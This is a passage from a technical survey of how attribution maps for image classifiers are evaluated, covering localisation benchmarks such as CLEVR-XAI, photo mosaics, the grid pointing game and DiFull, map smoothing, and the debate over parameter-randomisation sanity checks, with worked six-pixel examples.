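Integrated Gradients assigns almost no relevance to the background, so nearly all the relevance that misses the right object falls on other objects. Some of this may be correct, because finding the tiny cyan sphere requires ruling out the others. To check that the network relies mostly on the right object, Arras and colleagues ran a separate comparison using questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. The best methods scored about the same as before. Scores were also higher when the network was more confident (0.90 for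 LRP), which suggests that part of the shortfall comes from the network and not the methods.

The results for Integrated Gradients depend heavily on the baseline. Its mass accuracy was 0.71 with the average colour of the images as the baseline, but 0.27 with a black baseline. This is probably because a grey baseline makes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ close to zero across the grey background, which keeps the map off the background whether or not the network uses it. That is harmless in CLEVR, where the background is uninformative by design, but the high score is partly a result of the baseline rather than of what the network uses.

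Arras and colleagues also chose, for each method, the settings that scored best on this test. With the settings its inventors recommend, SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower. The best variant of LRP, which Samek helped to invent, passes scores back only along positive contributions, while the basic rule applied in every layer scored very poorly. The results also depended on how a pixel's red, green and blue scores were merged, and squaring them before adding them gave the highest mass accuracy. Squaring gives the largest scores more weight, and would raise the mass accuracy of map A from 0.60 to 0.67 without changing the order of the pixels.

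Guided backpropagation, which fails the parameter randomisation test, did better here than the plain gradient, which passes. Its map also clearly depended on the question, because a map that outlined all the objects equally would have put far less than 58 per cent on one of them. Arras and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the randomisation test, which they consider too far removed from explaining a real prediction. They acknowledge that the masks in their own test leave out the objects' shadows, which the network could use to recognise a shape.

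### Grids of photographs

*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) tests localisation on real photographs, which are much more complex than CLEVR scenes. It joins four photographs into a mosaic, two from a target class and two from other classes, and uses each method to explain the target class. The Focus score is the share of all positive scores that falls on the two target photographs. A map unrelated to the class would score 0.5 on average.

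Testing on mosaics of photographs needs only class labels and alters the photographs only at the seams. It also mostly avoids the objection about backgrounds, because a whole photograph counts as relevant, including the grass around a cow. LRP and Grad-CAM did consistently well, while SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients produced maps that did not depend much on the class.

A photograph of one class can contain evidence for another, so Arias-Duart and colleagues inspect the misplaced scores for signs of bias in the model. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) extends the mosaics to negative scores, which should fall on the photographs from other classes.

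The grid pointing game, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) introduced in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, uses a grid of n × n photographs, all from different classes. A method explains one class at a time, and its score is

L = (positive scores on the photograph of that class) / (positive scores on the whole grid)

A perfect map scores 1 and an evenly spread map scores 1/n². Böhle and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified confidently when shown individually, because a map can hardly highlight a photograph that gives the network little evidence for its class.

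Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, ran this test on two networks trained on ImageNet, VGG11 and ResNet18. They used 2 × 2 grids, so the chance level was 0.25, and computed 2,000 attributions per method. Every photograph was classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. At the level of input pixels, the gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients localised poorly. Their positive scores were almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. Grad-CAM, which explains the last convolutional layer, localised well.

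These results do not yet show that the gradient methods are unfaithful. In one grid, two photographs show dogs of different breeds. The network classifies each correctly on its own, but in the grid the features of one dog also affect the score for the other breed. Occlusion marks both dogs. Rao and colleagues concede that many attributions that appear to fail in the grid game may highlight features the network does use.

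### Cutting the connections

DiFull changes the network so that each photograph in the grid can influence only the score for its own class. Normally the convolutional layers process the whole grid, and the network then averages the evidence for each class over all positions, so every photograph can influence every class score. In DiFull, each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier at the end. This has the same effect as setting all the weights between different photographs to zero. Any attribution score outside the right photograph is then certainly wrong.

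Deleting pixels does not give the same guarantee, because a blacked-out patch can still influence a network through its shape and position (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*).

In the DiFull grids, the photographs at the top left and bottom right belong to the same class, but the bottom-right one has no connection to the output that the method has to explain. A method that highlights everything typical of the class will wrongly mark the bottom-right photograph too.

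| Method and layer | Grid pointing game | DiFull |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient methods, input pixels | poor | almost perfect |
| Gradient methods, last layer | very good for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input | almost perfect |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | good | worse, marks the disconnected photograph of the same class |
| Occlusion, input pixels | better at later layers | good |
| RISE, input pixels | poor | poor |

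RISE covers the image with random masks, 1,000 in this experiment, and scores each pixel by the model's output when that pixel is visible. A pixel that is visible in the same mask as relevant pixels gets the same credit from that mask as they do, which explains RISE's inconsistent results.

The gradient methods succeed in DiFull because a pixel with no connection to the output has a gradient of zero. The result for Integrated Gradients also follows from the dummy axiom, so one could have predicted it without the experiment. DiFull is most useful for methods without such a proof. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show whether the scores within the right photograph are correct.

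Grad-CAM fails because it averages the gradient over all positions. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 on each of the two photographs of the same class, and the output equals the activation on the first. The gradient is 1 on the first photograph and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by this average and gives each photograph a score of ½. Multiplying gradient and activation separately at each position would give the correct scores of 1 and 0. Layer-CAM, a variant that does this, did not have the problem.

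### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM normally explains only the end of the network. It treats the convolutional layers as fixed and identifies which cells of the last feature map matter to the classifier. Integrated Gradients and related methods usually trace the output back to the pixels, which is harder. Rao and colleagues therefore applied every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer.

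Much of the difference between methods then disappeared. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input localised about as well as Grad-CAM. At earlier layers, Grad-CAM localised very poorly. The 2023 experiments showed the same pattern on deeper networks. They also included LRP, which could outperform all the other methods, but only with rules carefully chosen for the architecture.

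The last layer is still not necessarily the best place to explain a network, because each cell there summarises a large area of the image. Enlarging the map to the size of the image does not reveal which pixels in that area made the cell active. Rao and colleagues describe a possible trade-off between how well a map localises and how much of the network it explains. The last layer may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether the network relied on the dog or the sofa, but not for someone checking for a few watermark pixels.

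With each method at its usual layer, Integrated Gradients did far better than Grad-CAM in CLEVR-XAI but worse in the grid game, so the choice of layer cannot fully explain the disagreement. Other differences between the tests probably contribute. The target in a 2 × 2 grid fills a quarter of the image, which a coarse map can easily mark, while many CLEVR objects cover only a few per cent. The photographs in a grid also have no uniform background that a suitable baseline could remove. A ranking from either test is therefore a poor guide to how the methods would rank on the other kind of image.

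### Smoothing an attribution map

Rao and colleagues found that smoothing the finished map with a Gaussian kernel greatly improved the localisation of Integrated Gradients at the input. This smoothing replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, in which nearby pixels count more. SmoothGrad instead averages maps from many noisy copies of the image. Zhang and colleagues had already blurred some of their maps in 2016 and reported a slight improvement.

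The improvement comes from positive and negative scores cancelling. Suppose the pixels of the correct photograph have scores of 3, −2, 3 and −2, and those of another have 2, −3, 2 and −3. The grid game counts only positive scores, so the result is 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6, not much above the chance level of 0.5 for two photographs. Averaging the scores within each photograph first gives every pixel of the correct one 0.5 and every pixel of the other −0.5. All the positive scores then lie in the correct photograph, so the result is 1.

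On VGG11, localisation improved steadily with kernel size. With a kernel 257 pixels wide, Integrated Gradients at the input did better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores also rose from 0.34 to 0.80, meaning that they increasingly succeeded and failed on the same images. But because each photograph in the grid is only 224 pixels wide, a kernel of this size can show which photograph matters but hardly anything about which part of it.

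Smoothing did not help gradient times input on ResNet18, or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation layers shift the values inside the network to centre on zero, which makes the sign of each contribution close to random. Averaging the contributions then no longer shows whether a region is evidence for or against the class.

Smoothing also gives scores to pixels that the model ignores. In DiFull, smoothing slightly lowered the results because scores leaked across the borders between photographs. The effect is clearer in the six-pixel model. The table compares map A with a version in which each pixel's score is averaged with those of its two neighbours. For a pixel at either end of the row, its own score is counted twice to replace the missing neighbour's.

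| | Map A | Map A after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of pixels 1 to 6 | 4, 2, 1, 0, 3, 0 | 3.33, 2.33, 1, 1.33, 1, 1 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Intersection over union | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Gini index | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Correlation with the effect of removal | 1.00 | 0.68 |

Two of the three localisation measures reach their maximum, even though the map is less accurate than before. Pixel 4, which has no effect on the output, gets 1.33 and now ranks above pixel 5, whose removal lowers the output by 3. The scores still sum to 10, so completeness holds, but the dummy axiom fails for pixels 4 and 6. The map is also much less sparse. Mass accuracy does not improve, because map A has no negative scores to cancel.

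Smoothing is still useful. A smoothed map is better than the raw one for identifying which of four photographs the network responded to, but it would be a mistake to read the smoothed scores as the contributions of single pixels.

### Measuring localisation and faithfulness side by side

More recent studies report localisation alongside other properties, not as a substitute for them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, tested twelve methods on five ImageNet networks for localisation, robustness and faithfulness. They added random noise to each image 100 times and recorded which pixels stayed among the top K per cent of the attribution map. If a pixel did so often enough, a theorem guarantees, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that it stays in the top group of the smoothed map under any sufficiently small change to the image.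 Robustness is the share of pixels guaranteed to stay either in the top group or out of it. Localisation is the share of the guaranteed top pixels that fall on the right photograph in a 2 × 2 grid.

On ResNet-18, the gradient and guided backpropagation at the last layer were among the most robust methods, yet they localised no better than chance. Deleting their top pixels still sharply reduced the network's confidence. Anani and colleagues noticed that both methods produce almost the same grid-like pattern for every image, and suspect that deleting such a pattern disrupts the network wherever the object is. If so, these maps passed the robustness and deletion tests without identifying the relevant region, and only the localisation test detected the failure. Localisation can therefore be a useful check, even though it is a poor definition of a correct map.

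RISE had almost perfect localisation for the top 10 per cent of pixels in this study, although it had done poorly in the grid game of Rao and colleagues. The difference in scoring probably explains much of this. RISE gives every pixel some positive score, and the original game counts all those small scores against it, while this study leaves them out by counting only the top pixels.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM. Their method, SVD-Fusion CAM, arranges the gradient as a matrix of positions and channels and keeps only its strongest patterns. HiResCAM keeps the whole gradient and multiplies it with the activation at each position. The table shows results on photographs from VOC 2012. The insertion score measures the network's confidence as the experimenter restores pixels in order of their scores.

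| Method | Lift | Pointing game | Intersection over union | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 1.71 | 94.7% | 26.1% | 0.349 | 0.848 |
| HiResCAM | 1.63 | 91.4% | 34.8% | 0.341 | 0.854 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.53 | 89.0% | 37.8% | 0.361 | 0.837 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.40 | 88.2% | 42.8% | 0.372 | 0.821 |
| LayerCAM | 1.37 | 84.8% | 39.8% | 0.371 | 0.813 |
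| Eigen-CAM | 1.02 | 55.5% | 17.1% | 0.573 | 0.640 |

Lift and faithfulness mostly agree here. Methods that concentrate their scores inside the boxes also tend to find the pixels the network relies on, perhaps because these objects are large and the network mainly uses them. Among the top methods, SVD-Fusion CAM is a small exception, as it localises better than HiResCAM but is no more faithful. For these photographs it keeps only the strongest pattern, which holds about a third of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared values). This makes the map more concentrated but discards information about the model.

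Intersection over union ranks the first five methods almost in reverse. The boxes cover 44 per cent of the image on average, and a diffuse map fills a large box better than a concentrated map does. For objects that cover less than a tenth of the image, SVD-Fusion CAM also had the highest overlap. The conflict between localisation and sparseness on large objects comes from intersection over union, since lift and the pointing game do not show it.

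A map's resolution also limits localisation. The map peaks at cell centres, and the last layer of the VOC network has only 7 × 7 cells, so an object that covers fewer than about four cells can lie between the centres. Adding a layer with 28 × 28 cells raised the pointing game result by 21.4 percentage points for objects covering less than 5 per cent of the image, but by only 1.0 point for those covering more than 35 per cent. On brain scans, where the targets are small, one of the methods that was better at pointing produced maps that barely changed when the classifier was randomised.

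Segmentation models assign a class to every pixel, so an explanation concerns a whole region, such as all the pixels labelled "dog". In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) test these explanations by covering the highest-scoring 20 per cent of pixels inside the region and recording the relative fall in the model's average confidence there. They then repeat this with the highest-scoring 20 per cent of pixels outside the region. They define leakage as the size of the change from covering the outside pixels divided by the size of the change from covering the inside ones, and treat a high value as a fault.

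The comparison covered four methods, three networks and two datasets. A method that covers one square of the image at a time and records the effect had the largest fall when pixels inside the region were covered and the smallest change when pixels outside it were covered. This is partly expected, because both the method and the test cover parts of the image. A gradient method was the fastest and the most stable under small changes to the image. A combination of the two ranked between them on faithfulness and stability. Looking at the maps would not have revealed this trade-off.

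The leakage measure also raises the problem of background evidence. If covering pixels outside the region changes the model's confidence, the model did use those pixels, and high scores for them are correct. For the gradient method on one network, covering outside pixels changed the confidence by an average of about 2.6 times its original value. Confidence cannot fall by more than its original value, so covering these pixels must have made the network much more confident on some images.

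In the six-pixel model, the same calculation with one pixel inside and one outside gives map A a leakage of 0.75. Removing pixel 1 lowers the output by 4, and removing pixel 5, map A's highest-scoring background pixel, lowers it by 3. The map (4,2,0,1,0,0) wrongly marks pixel 4 as the most important part of the background. Removing pixel 4 does not change the output, so this map has a leakage of zero.

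## Experiments that randomise the model's parameters

Map C of the six-pixel model has a perfect localisation score, although anyone could draw it without running the model. Changing the model while keeping the image the same exposes such a map. Suppose a random redraw gives the six pixels the weights 2, 3, 0, 4, 1 and 0, so that the model becomes

f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₄ + x₅

Both models output 10 when every pixel is 1, but they divide that output differently among the pixels. The last column of the table gives the correlation between each method's old and new maps.

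| | Scores before | Scores after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 4, 2, 1, 0, 3, 0 | 2, 3, 0, 4, 1, 0 | 0.03 |
| Map B | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | −0.20 |
| Map C | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |

Map C stays the same, so it cannot explain either model. But we cannot tell from the correlations which of the other two maps is better. Map B has a lower correlation than map A, although it leaves out three of the four pixels that each model uses. Random numbers drawn separately for each model would have an average correlation of 0, which is also lower than map A's.

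### Cascading, layer-by-layer and label randomisation

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this kind of test on real networks. They used two large image networks, Inception v3 for ImageNet photographs and Inception v4 for X-rays, and smaller networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Their main test, cascading randomisation, works as follows:

1. Explain an image with the trained network and keep the map.
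2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and explain the same image again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain. Inception v3 took 17 such steps.
4. After each step, compare the new map with the original.

Layer-by-layer randomisation redraws one layer at a time and leaves all the others trained, which shows which layers a map depends on.

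A separate test shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a shirt may carry the label "boot". Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it had memorised the shuffled labels of more than 95 per cent of the training images, while its accuracy on new images stayed at chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same map for a CT scan as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the map explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

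They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two were Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels by score, computed with signed scores and with absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch on average level, amount of variation and whether the two vary together. The fourth correlates histograms of the edge directions in the two maps. As a check, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and all four values were close to 0.

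### Which maps changed

| Method | After redrawing the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes | changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | changes | changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | barely changes | changes, but still marks most of the digit |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | looks similar, but the signs are scrambled | signs change, but the digit stays visible |

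The most worrying example came from an X-ray in a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones. The guided backpropagation map of a trained network was almost indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also barely changed in the photograph tests.

In the Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised. The rank correlation of the absolute values also stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline persists because the method multiplies the gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a black baseline, this factor is the pixel's value, so even a random gradient produces a noisy version of the picture.

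Two of these results need qualifying. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but by SSIM on ImageNet it was in the same high-similarity group as guided backpropagation. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that a bug in the original code had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when early layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation still failed their own version of the test, because its maps did not change when they randomised the last layer.

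Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Its output closely resembles guided backpropagation maps. Part of the resemblance comes from the convolutional architecture. In a network with one layer and a single 3 × 3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. A plain patch of sky activates the same units throughout, so the gradient is constant there and changes only near an edge.

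### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image in a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and enough filters. This holds whichever class the method is supposed to explain.

A two-pixel patch is enough to show how this happens. Eight filters point in evenly spaced directions: (1,0), (1,1), (0,1), (−1,1), (−1,0), (−1,−1), (0,−1) and (1,−1). Each filter feeds two ReLU units, one that adds its value to the output and one that subtracts the same value, so the output is 0 for every input. In this example, the patch is (3,1).

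1. A unit is active only if its filter's weighted sum of the patch is positive. This is true of (1,0), (1,1), (0,1) and (1,−1).
2. The gradient adds up the filters of the active units, with a minus sign for the units that lower the output. Everything cancels and the result is (0,0), which is correct for a network that ignores its input.
3. Guided backpropagation discards the negative values, so only the units that raise the output remain. Their filters add up to (3,1), which is the patch itself.

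A patch of (1,3) likewise comes back as (1,3). With so few filters the match is not always exact. For example, (2,1) comes back as (3,1). In general, the active filters all lie on the same side as the patch, and with many random filters the parts perpendicular to the patch cancel, leaving a copy of it. For 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, about 1,000 filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. Without convolution, each filter must cover the whole image, so a good copy requires far more filters. Even 70,000 hidden units produced a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

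In a trained network, the filters no longer point in all directions. Those in the first layer mostly detect edges, so patches without edges activate few units and drop out of the map, leaving a clean outline on an empty background. People like these maps because they are copies of the photograph with the plain areas removed. The viewer recognises the bird and takes the map as confirmation that the network recognised it too.

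Nie and colleagues also explain why the guided backpropagation map hardly depends on the class. In VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, the weights leading into different units of the first fully connected layer have almost the same distribution. Guided backpropagation therefore produces nearly the same map from each of these units, and combining them differently for each class makes little difference. In one experiment, a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made the network classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The change significantly altered the gradient map but hardly affected the guided backpropagation map.

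Randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred the guided backpropagation maps, while randomising the fully connected layers left them almost unchanged. The maps therefore provide some information about what the early layers can detect, but very little about why the network chose one class over another.

### Rules that pass back only positive scores

Sixt and colleagues found a related problem in the variant of LRP that passes scores back only along positive contributions. This variant multiplies the scores at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. They proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which produces scores in the same proportions whatever the starting scores.

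Suppose each layer has two units. The first unit passes 60 per cent of its score to the first unit in the layer below and 40 per cent to the second. The second unit passes 30 per cent to the first unit below and 70 per cent to the second. The table shows the scores for two classes at each layer, with one class starting at the first unit and the other at the second.

| Layers passed | Scores for class 1 | Scores for class 2 |
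|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.43, 0.57 | 0.43, 0.57 |

After five layers, the two classes have the same map. The gradient avoids this because its matrices also contain negative numbers.

Sixt and colleagues tested eight families of methods that modify backpropagation, mainly on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the positive-only rule gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Only DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input in these networks, avoided the problem. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative scores influence each other. When they removed only this mixing, DeepLIFT failed as well, which is good evidence that the missing negative scores cause the failure.

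The same positive-only rule had the best localisation in the CLEVR-XAI test, where its maps clearly depended on the question. The two findings are probably compatible, because the question is part of the network's input and a new question changes the activations the rule uses. Sixt and colleagues explained two classes using the same activations, so only the starting scores differed. A map can therefore follow the input closely and still be useless for comparing two possible answers.

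Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, combine the two explanations. They show that guided backpropagation, the positive-only LRP rule and two related methods all remove terms that would make the map less like the input. For a random network with one hidden layer, they prove that the map is approximately the input image. Their proof assumes only that the filters are equally likely to point in any direction, whereas Nie and colleagues assumed a normal distribution. They conclude that these maps show the input information used in a decision and should not be read as importance scores. This could explain why the maps do well in deletion tests, but the maps would not help a user who wants to know why the network answered "cat" and not "dog".

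### Absolute values and black pixels

Adebayo and colleagues had published a first version of their results earlier in 2018. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, they reported that networks with random weights produced explanations similar to those from trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in a note on that paper, defended Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent. They traced the similarity on MNIST to two choices in the analysis.

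One choice was to include the black pixels, which make up nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image. With a black baseline, these pixels all score exactly zero for any network, and shared zeros raise the rank correlation. If half the pixels are zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated positive numbers, the correlation is above 0.8. With 80 per cent zeros, it is about 0.98. In the six-pixel model, adding 24 black pixels would raise the ordinary correlation for map A from 0.03 to 0.51.

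The other choice was to take absolute values. If every weight in the six-pixel model changed sign, the signed correlation for map A would be −1 and the absolute correlation would be 1. On MNIST, Sundararajan and Taly found that the signed correlation fell to 0 as they randomised the network. When they left out the black pixels, the absolute correlation fell to about 0.4. They could explain this remaining correlation, because multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors gives an average correlation of 0.42.

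They also objected to scaling every map to the same brightness for display. This hides the drop in the sum of the scores, which approached zero as the network lost its trained weights.

In their full paper, Adebayo and colleagues report the correlations with and without the scores' signs, and agree that the signed correlation falls to zero. But they point out that people judge the maps by eye, and that an analyst could easily mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one. Both sides seem right, because the scores of Integrated Gradients do depend on the weights, but a common way of displaying them hides much of that dependence. Showing positive and negative scores in different colours helps, although the shape of the digit remains visible either way. Sundararajan and Taly accept that the display of attribution maps needs more work.

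### Dependence on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a good method fail the randomisation test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit. The map for a random network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps would then be similar because of the task, not the method. ImageNet photographs could have the same effect, since they usually have one central object.

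The task is a confounder because it affects both the trained model and the images used for the test. One can correct for this by comparing trained and random models on several tasks and averaging the differences, weighting each task by the probability that the image came from it.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the correct map should look different from that of a random network. In one, the network had to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image could contain both a digit and a geometric shape, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In a third, they placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. The gradient and guided backpropagation both passed. In the espresso example, they marked both photographs when the network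 had random weights, but only the espresso after training.

These results show that guided backpropagation maps are not independent of the model, and that a failure on MNIST alone is weak evidence. But they do not refute the objection of Nie and colleagues. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with completely random ones, and training may have made the convolutional layers stop responding to the baboon. Guided backpropagation maps would reflect this change even if they were the same for every class. Ruling this out would require randomising only the last layers or comparing the maps for two classes. Yona and Greenfeld do not dispute that a useful explanation must depend on the model, but they conclude that this condition may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

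### Noise and surviving activations

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began by showing that an occlusion test and cascading randomisation rank explanation methods differently. For the occlusion test, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each ImageNet photograph with patches from a blurred copy and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did substantially better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but guided backpropagation did worse than all three under cascading randomisation.

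The occlusion test may have favoured guided backpropagation, because blurring removes edges and texture, and this method concentrates its scores on edges. Several of the researchers also helped to develop LRP, so they have a stake in the question. But their criticisms of the randomisation test do not depend on the occlusion results.

They first show that noise does well on it. Let A and B be the same patch in the maps before and after randomisation, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB. The SSIM is

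(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The first fraction is never larger than 1 in absolute value, because 2ab is at most a² + b². If the covariance cannot be negative, the second fraction is smallest when the covariance is zero, as it is for unrelated noise. The lowest expected SSIM is then at most

C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

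If C₂ is 0.0009, a common value for maps scaled from 0 to 1, and each map has a variance of 0.05, this is about 0.009. A program that produced random numbers without using the model would therefore get a nearly perfect result.

Noise is optimal only if the covariance cannot be negative. A map can score below zero without being random, as Map B did with a correlation of −0.20. Dropping the condition does not fix the test, because noise would still score very close to zero. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the average squared difference between maps. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary erratically from pixel to pixel, much like noise. A low similarity for the gradient may therefore come partly from the new weights and partly from this noise, and the test cannot separate the two.

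Their other criticism is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. They give three reasons:

- If the lower layers do not respond to a feature, nothing built on top of them can respond to it either. The feature should score zero before and after randomisation.
- Some networks have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original ones.
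- Strong activations tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose a unit receives two equally large groups of inputs, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more.

A method's maps could thus change more than the model justifies, and a ranking by similarity would put that method first. Binder and colleagues accept the test only as a check on whether randomisation affects the map at all, and reject it as a way to rank the methods that pass. This use is close to the test's original purpose, since Adebayo and colleagues proposed it to rule out methods for particular tasks. One could refine the test by excluding features that the lower layers ignore, or the part of the map that comes through skip connections. But such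 corrections depend on the architecture, so the test would lose its generality.

The argument about surviving activations is only a partial defence of guided backpropagation. It explains why maps made before and after randomisation should share some structure, but not why the method should produce almost the same map for two classes that the trained network can distinguish.

### Averaging noisy copies and measuring entropy

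Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test by randomising the layers from the bottom up, as Binder and colleagues had suggested, so that trained lower layers could not keep supplying the same features. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, classification accuracy fell to chance after the first layer was randomised, whether they started from the top or the bottom. But the maps changed faster with bottom-up randomisation, and those from guided backpropagation and the positive-only LRP rule no longer looked almost unchanged.

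That improvement is hard to interpret because Nie and colleagues had already found that guided backpropagation depends mainly on the early layers, so we would expect its maps to change when those layers are randomised first. The bottom-up order avoids one bias but makes it harder to notice when a method is insensitive to the last layers, where the network distinguishes between classes.

Their smooth version of the test reduces the influence of noise. It adds random noise to the image 50 times, averages the 50 resulting maps for both the original and the randomised network, and compares the two averages. The similarity rose strongly for gradient-based methods, including the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, and barely changed for guided backpropagation. This supports the claim that noise had improved the gradient's results. But the comparison between methods changed little, with the largest gap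 in SSIM between any two methods narrowing from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

Using up to 300 copies made little further difference. Hedström and colleagues concede that noisiness is arguably a property of the method, so removing it may misrepresent how the method performs in use. SmoothGrad also averages gradient maps over noisy copies, so the smooth test of the gradient is in effect a test of SmoothGrad.

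Their efficient version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It explains the image once with the trained network and once with a completely random one, and computes

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

To find the entropy of a map, Hedström and colleagues sort its scores into 100 bins of equal width and calculate −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. This differs from the entropy that Bhatt and colleagues use for sparseness, where pᵢ is a pixel's share of the total score. Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network's output is more uncertain, so the explanation should become more complex, and they treat a larger rise in entropy as a better result.

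The efficient test thus uses a complexity measure to assess sensitivity, which can give misleading results. In the running example, the redrawn weights are the old ones in a different order, so map A contains the same six numbers before and after. Its entropy does not change, so its result is 0, the same as for maps B and C. The test therefore cannot distinguish map A, which follows the model exactly, from an outline that ignores the model. The Gini index would have the same problem. A redraw will rarely just reorder the scores of a real network, but any measure that ignores position can fail to detect that a map's scores have moved to different pixels.

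Hedström and colleagues applied the efficient test to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best. Guided backpropagation, which had done worse than the gradient and SmoothGrad in the original test, now ranked above them. Random attributions, included as a control, scored lower than in the original test, as they should. In some settings, however, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a variant of LRP scored slightly lower than the random attributions.

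They compared the tests by making small changes to the images or weights, which should not affect the results, and disruptive changes, which should. A perfectly reliable test would score 1. Across 16 combinations of tasks and groups of methods, the average was 0.61 for the original test, 0.62 for the smooth version and 0.65 for the efficient one. The original never scored best, but many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. A test can also be reliable in this sense and still measure the wrong thing.

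The maps from all ten methods, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree under randomisation, so all ten pass by the pass-or-fail standard of Binder and colleagues. Researchers still use the test to identify failures. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey gave guided backpropagation as their example of "sanity-check failure", and others have extended the idea to language models with random weights. The disagreement over guided backpropagation is largely about which weights to randomise. Its maps change when the early layers are randomised, but a map that explains why a network preferred one class to another must also change when the last layer is randomised.

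## Randomisation tests of sparse autoencoders

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether heatmaps depend on what a model has learned. The same question applies to methods that explain a model's internal features. For language models, a popular method of this kind is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers train it after the language model, which stays unchanged. They hope that each feature will correspond to a concept the model has learned, such as legal terminology.

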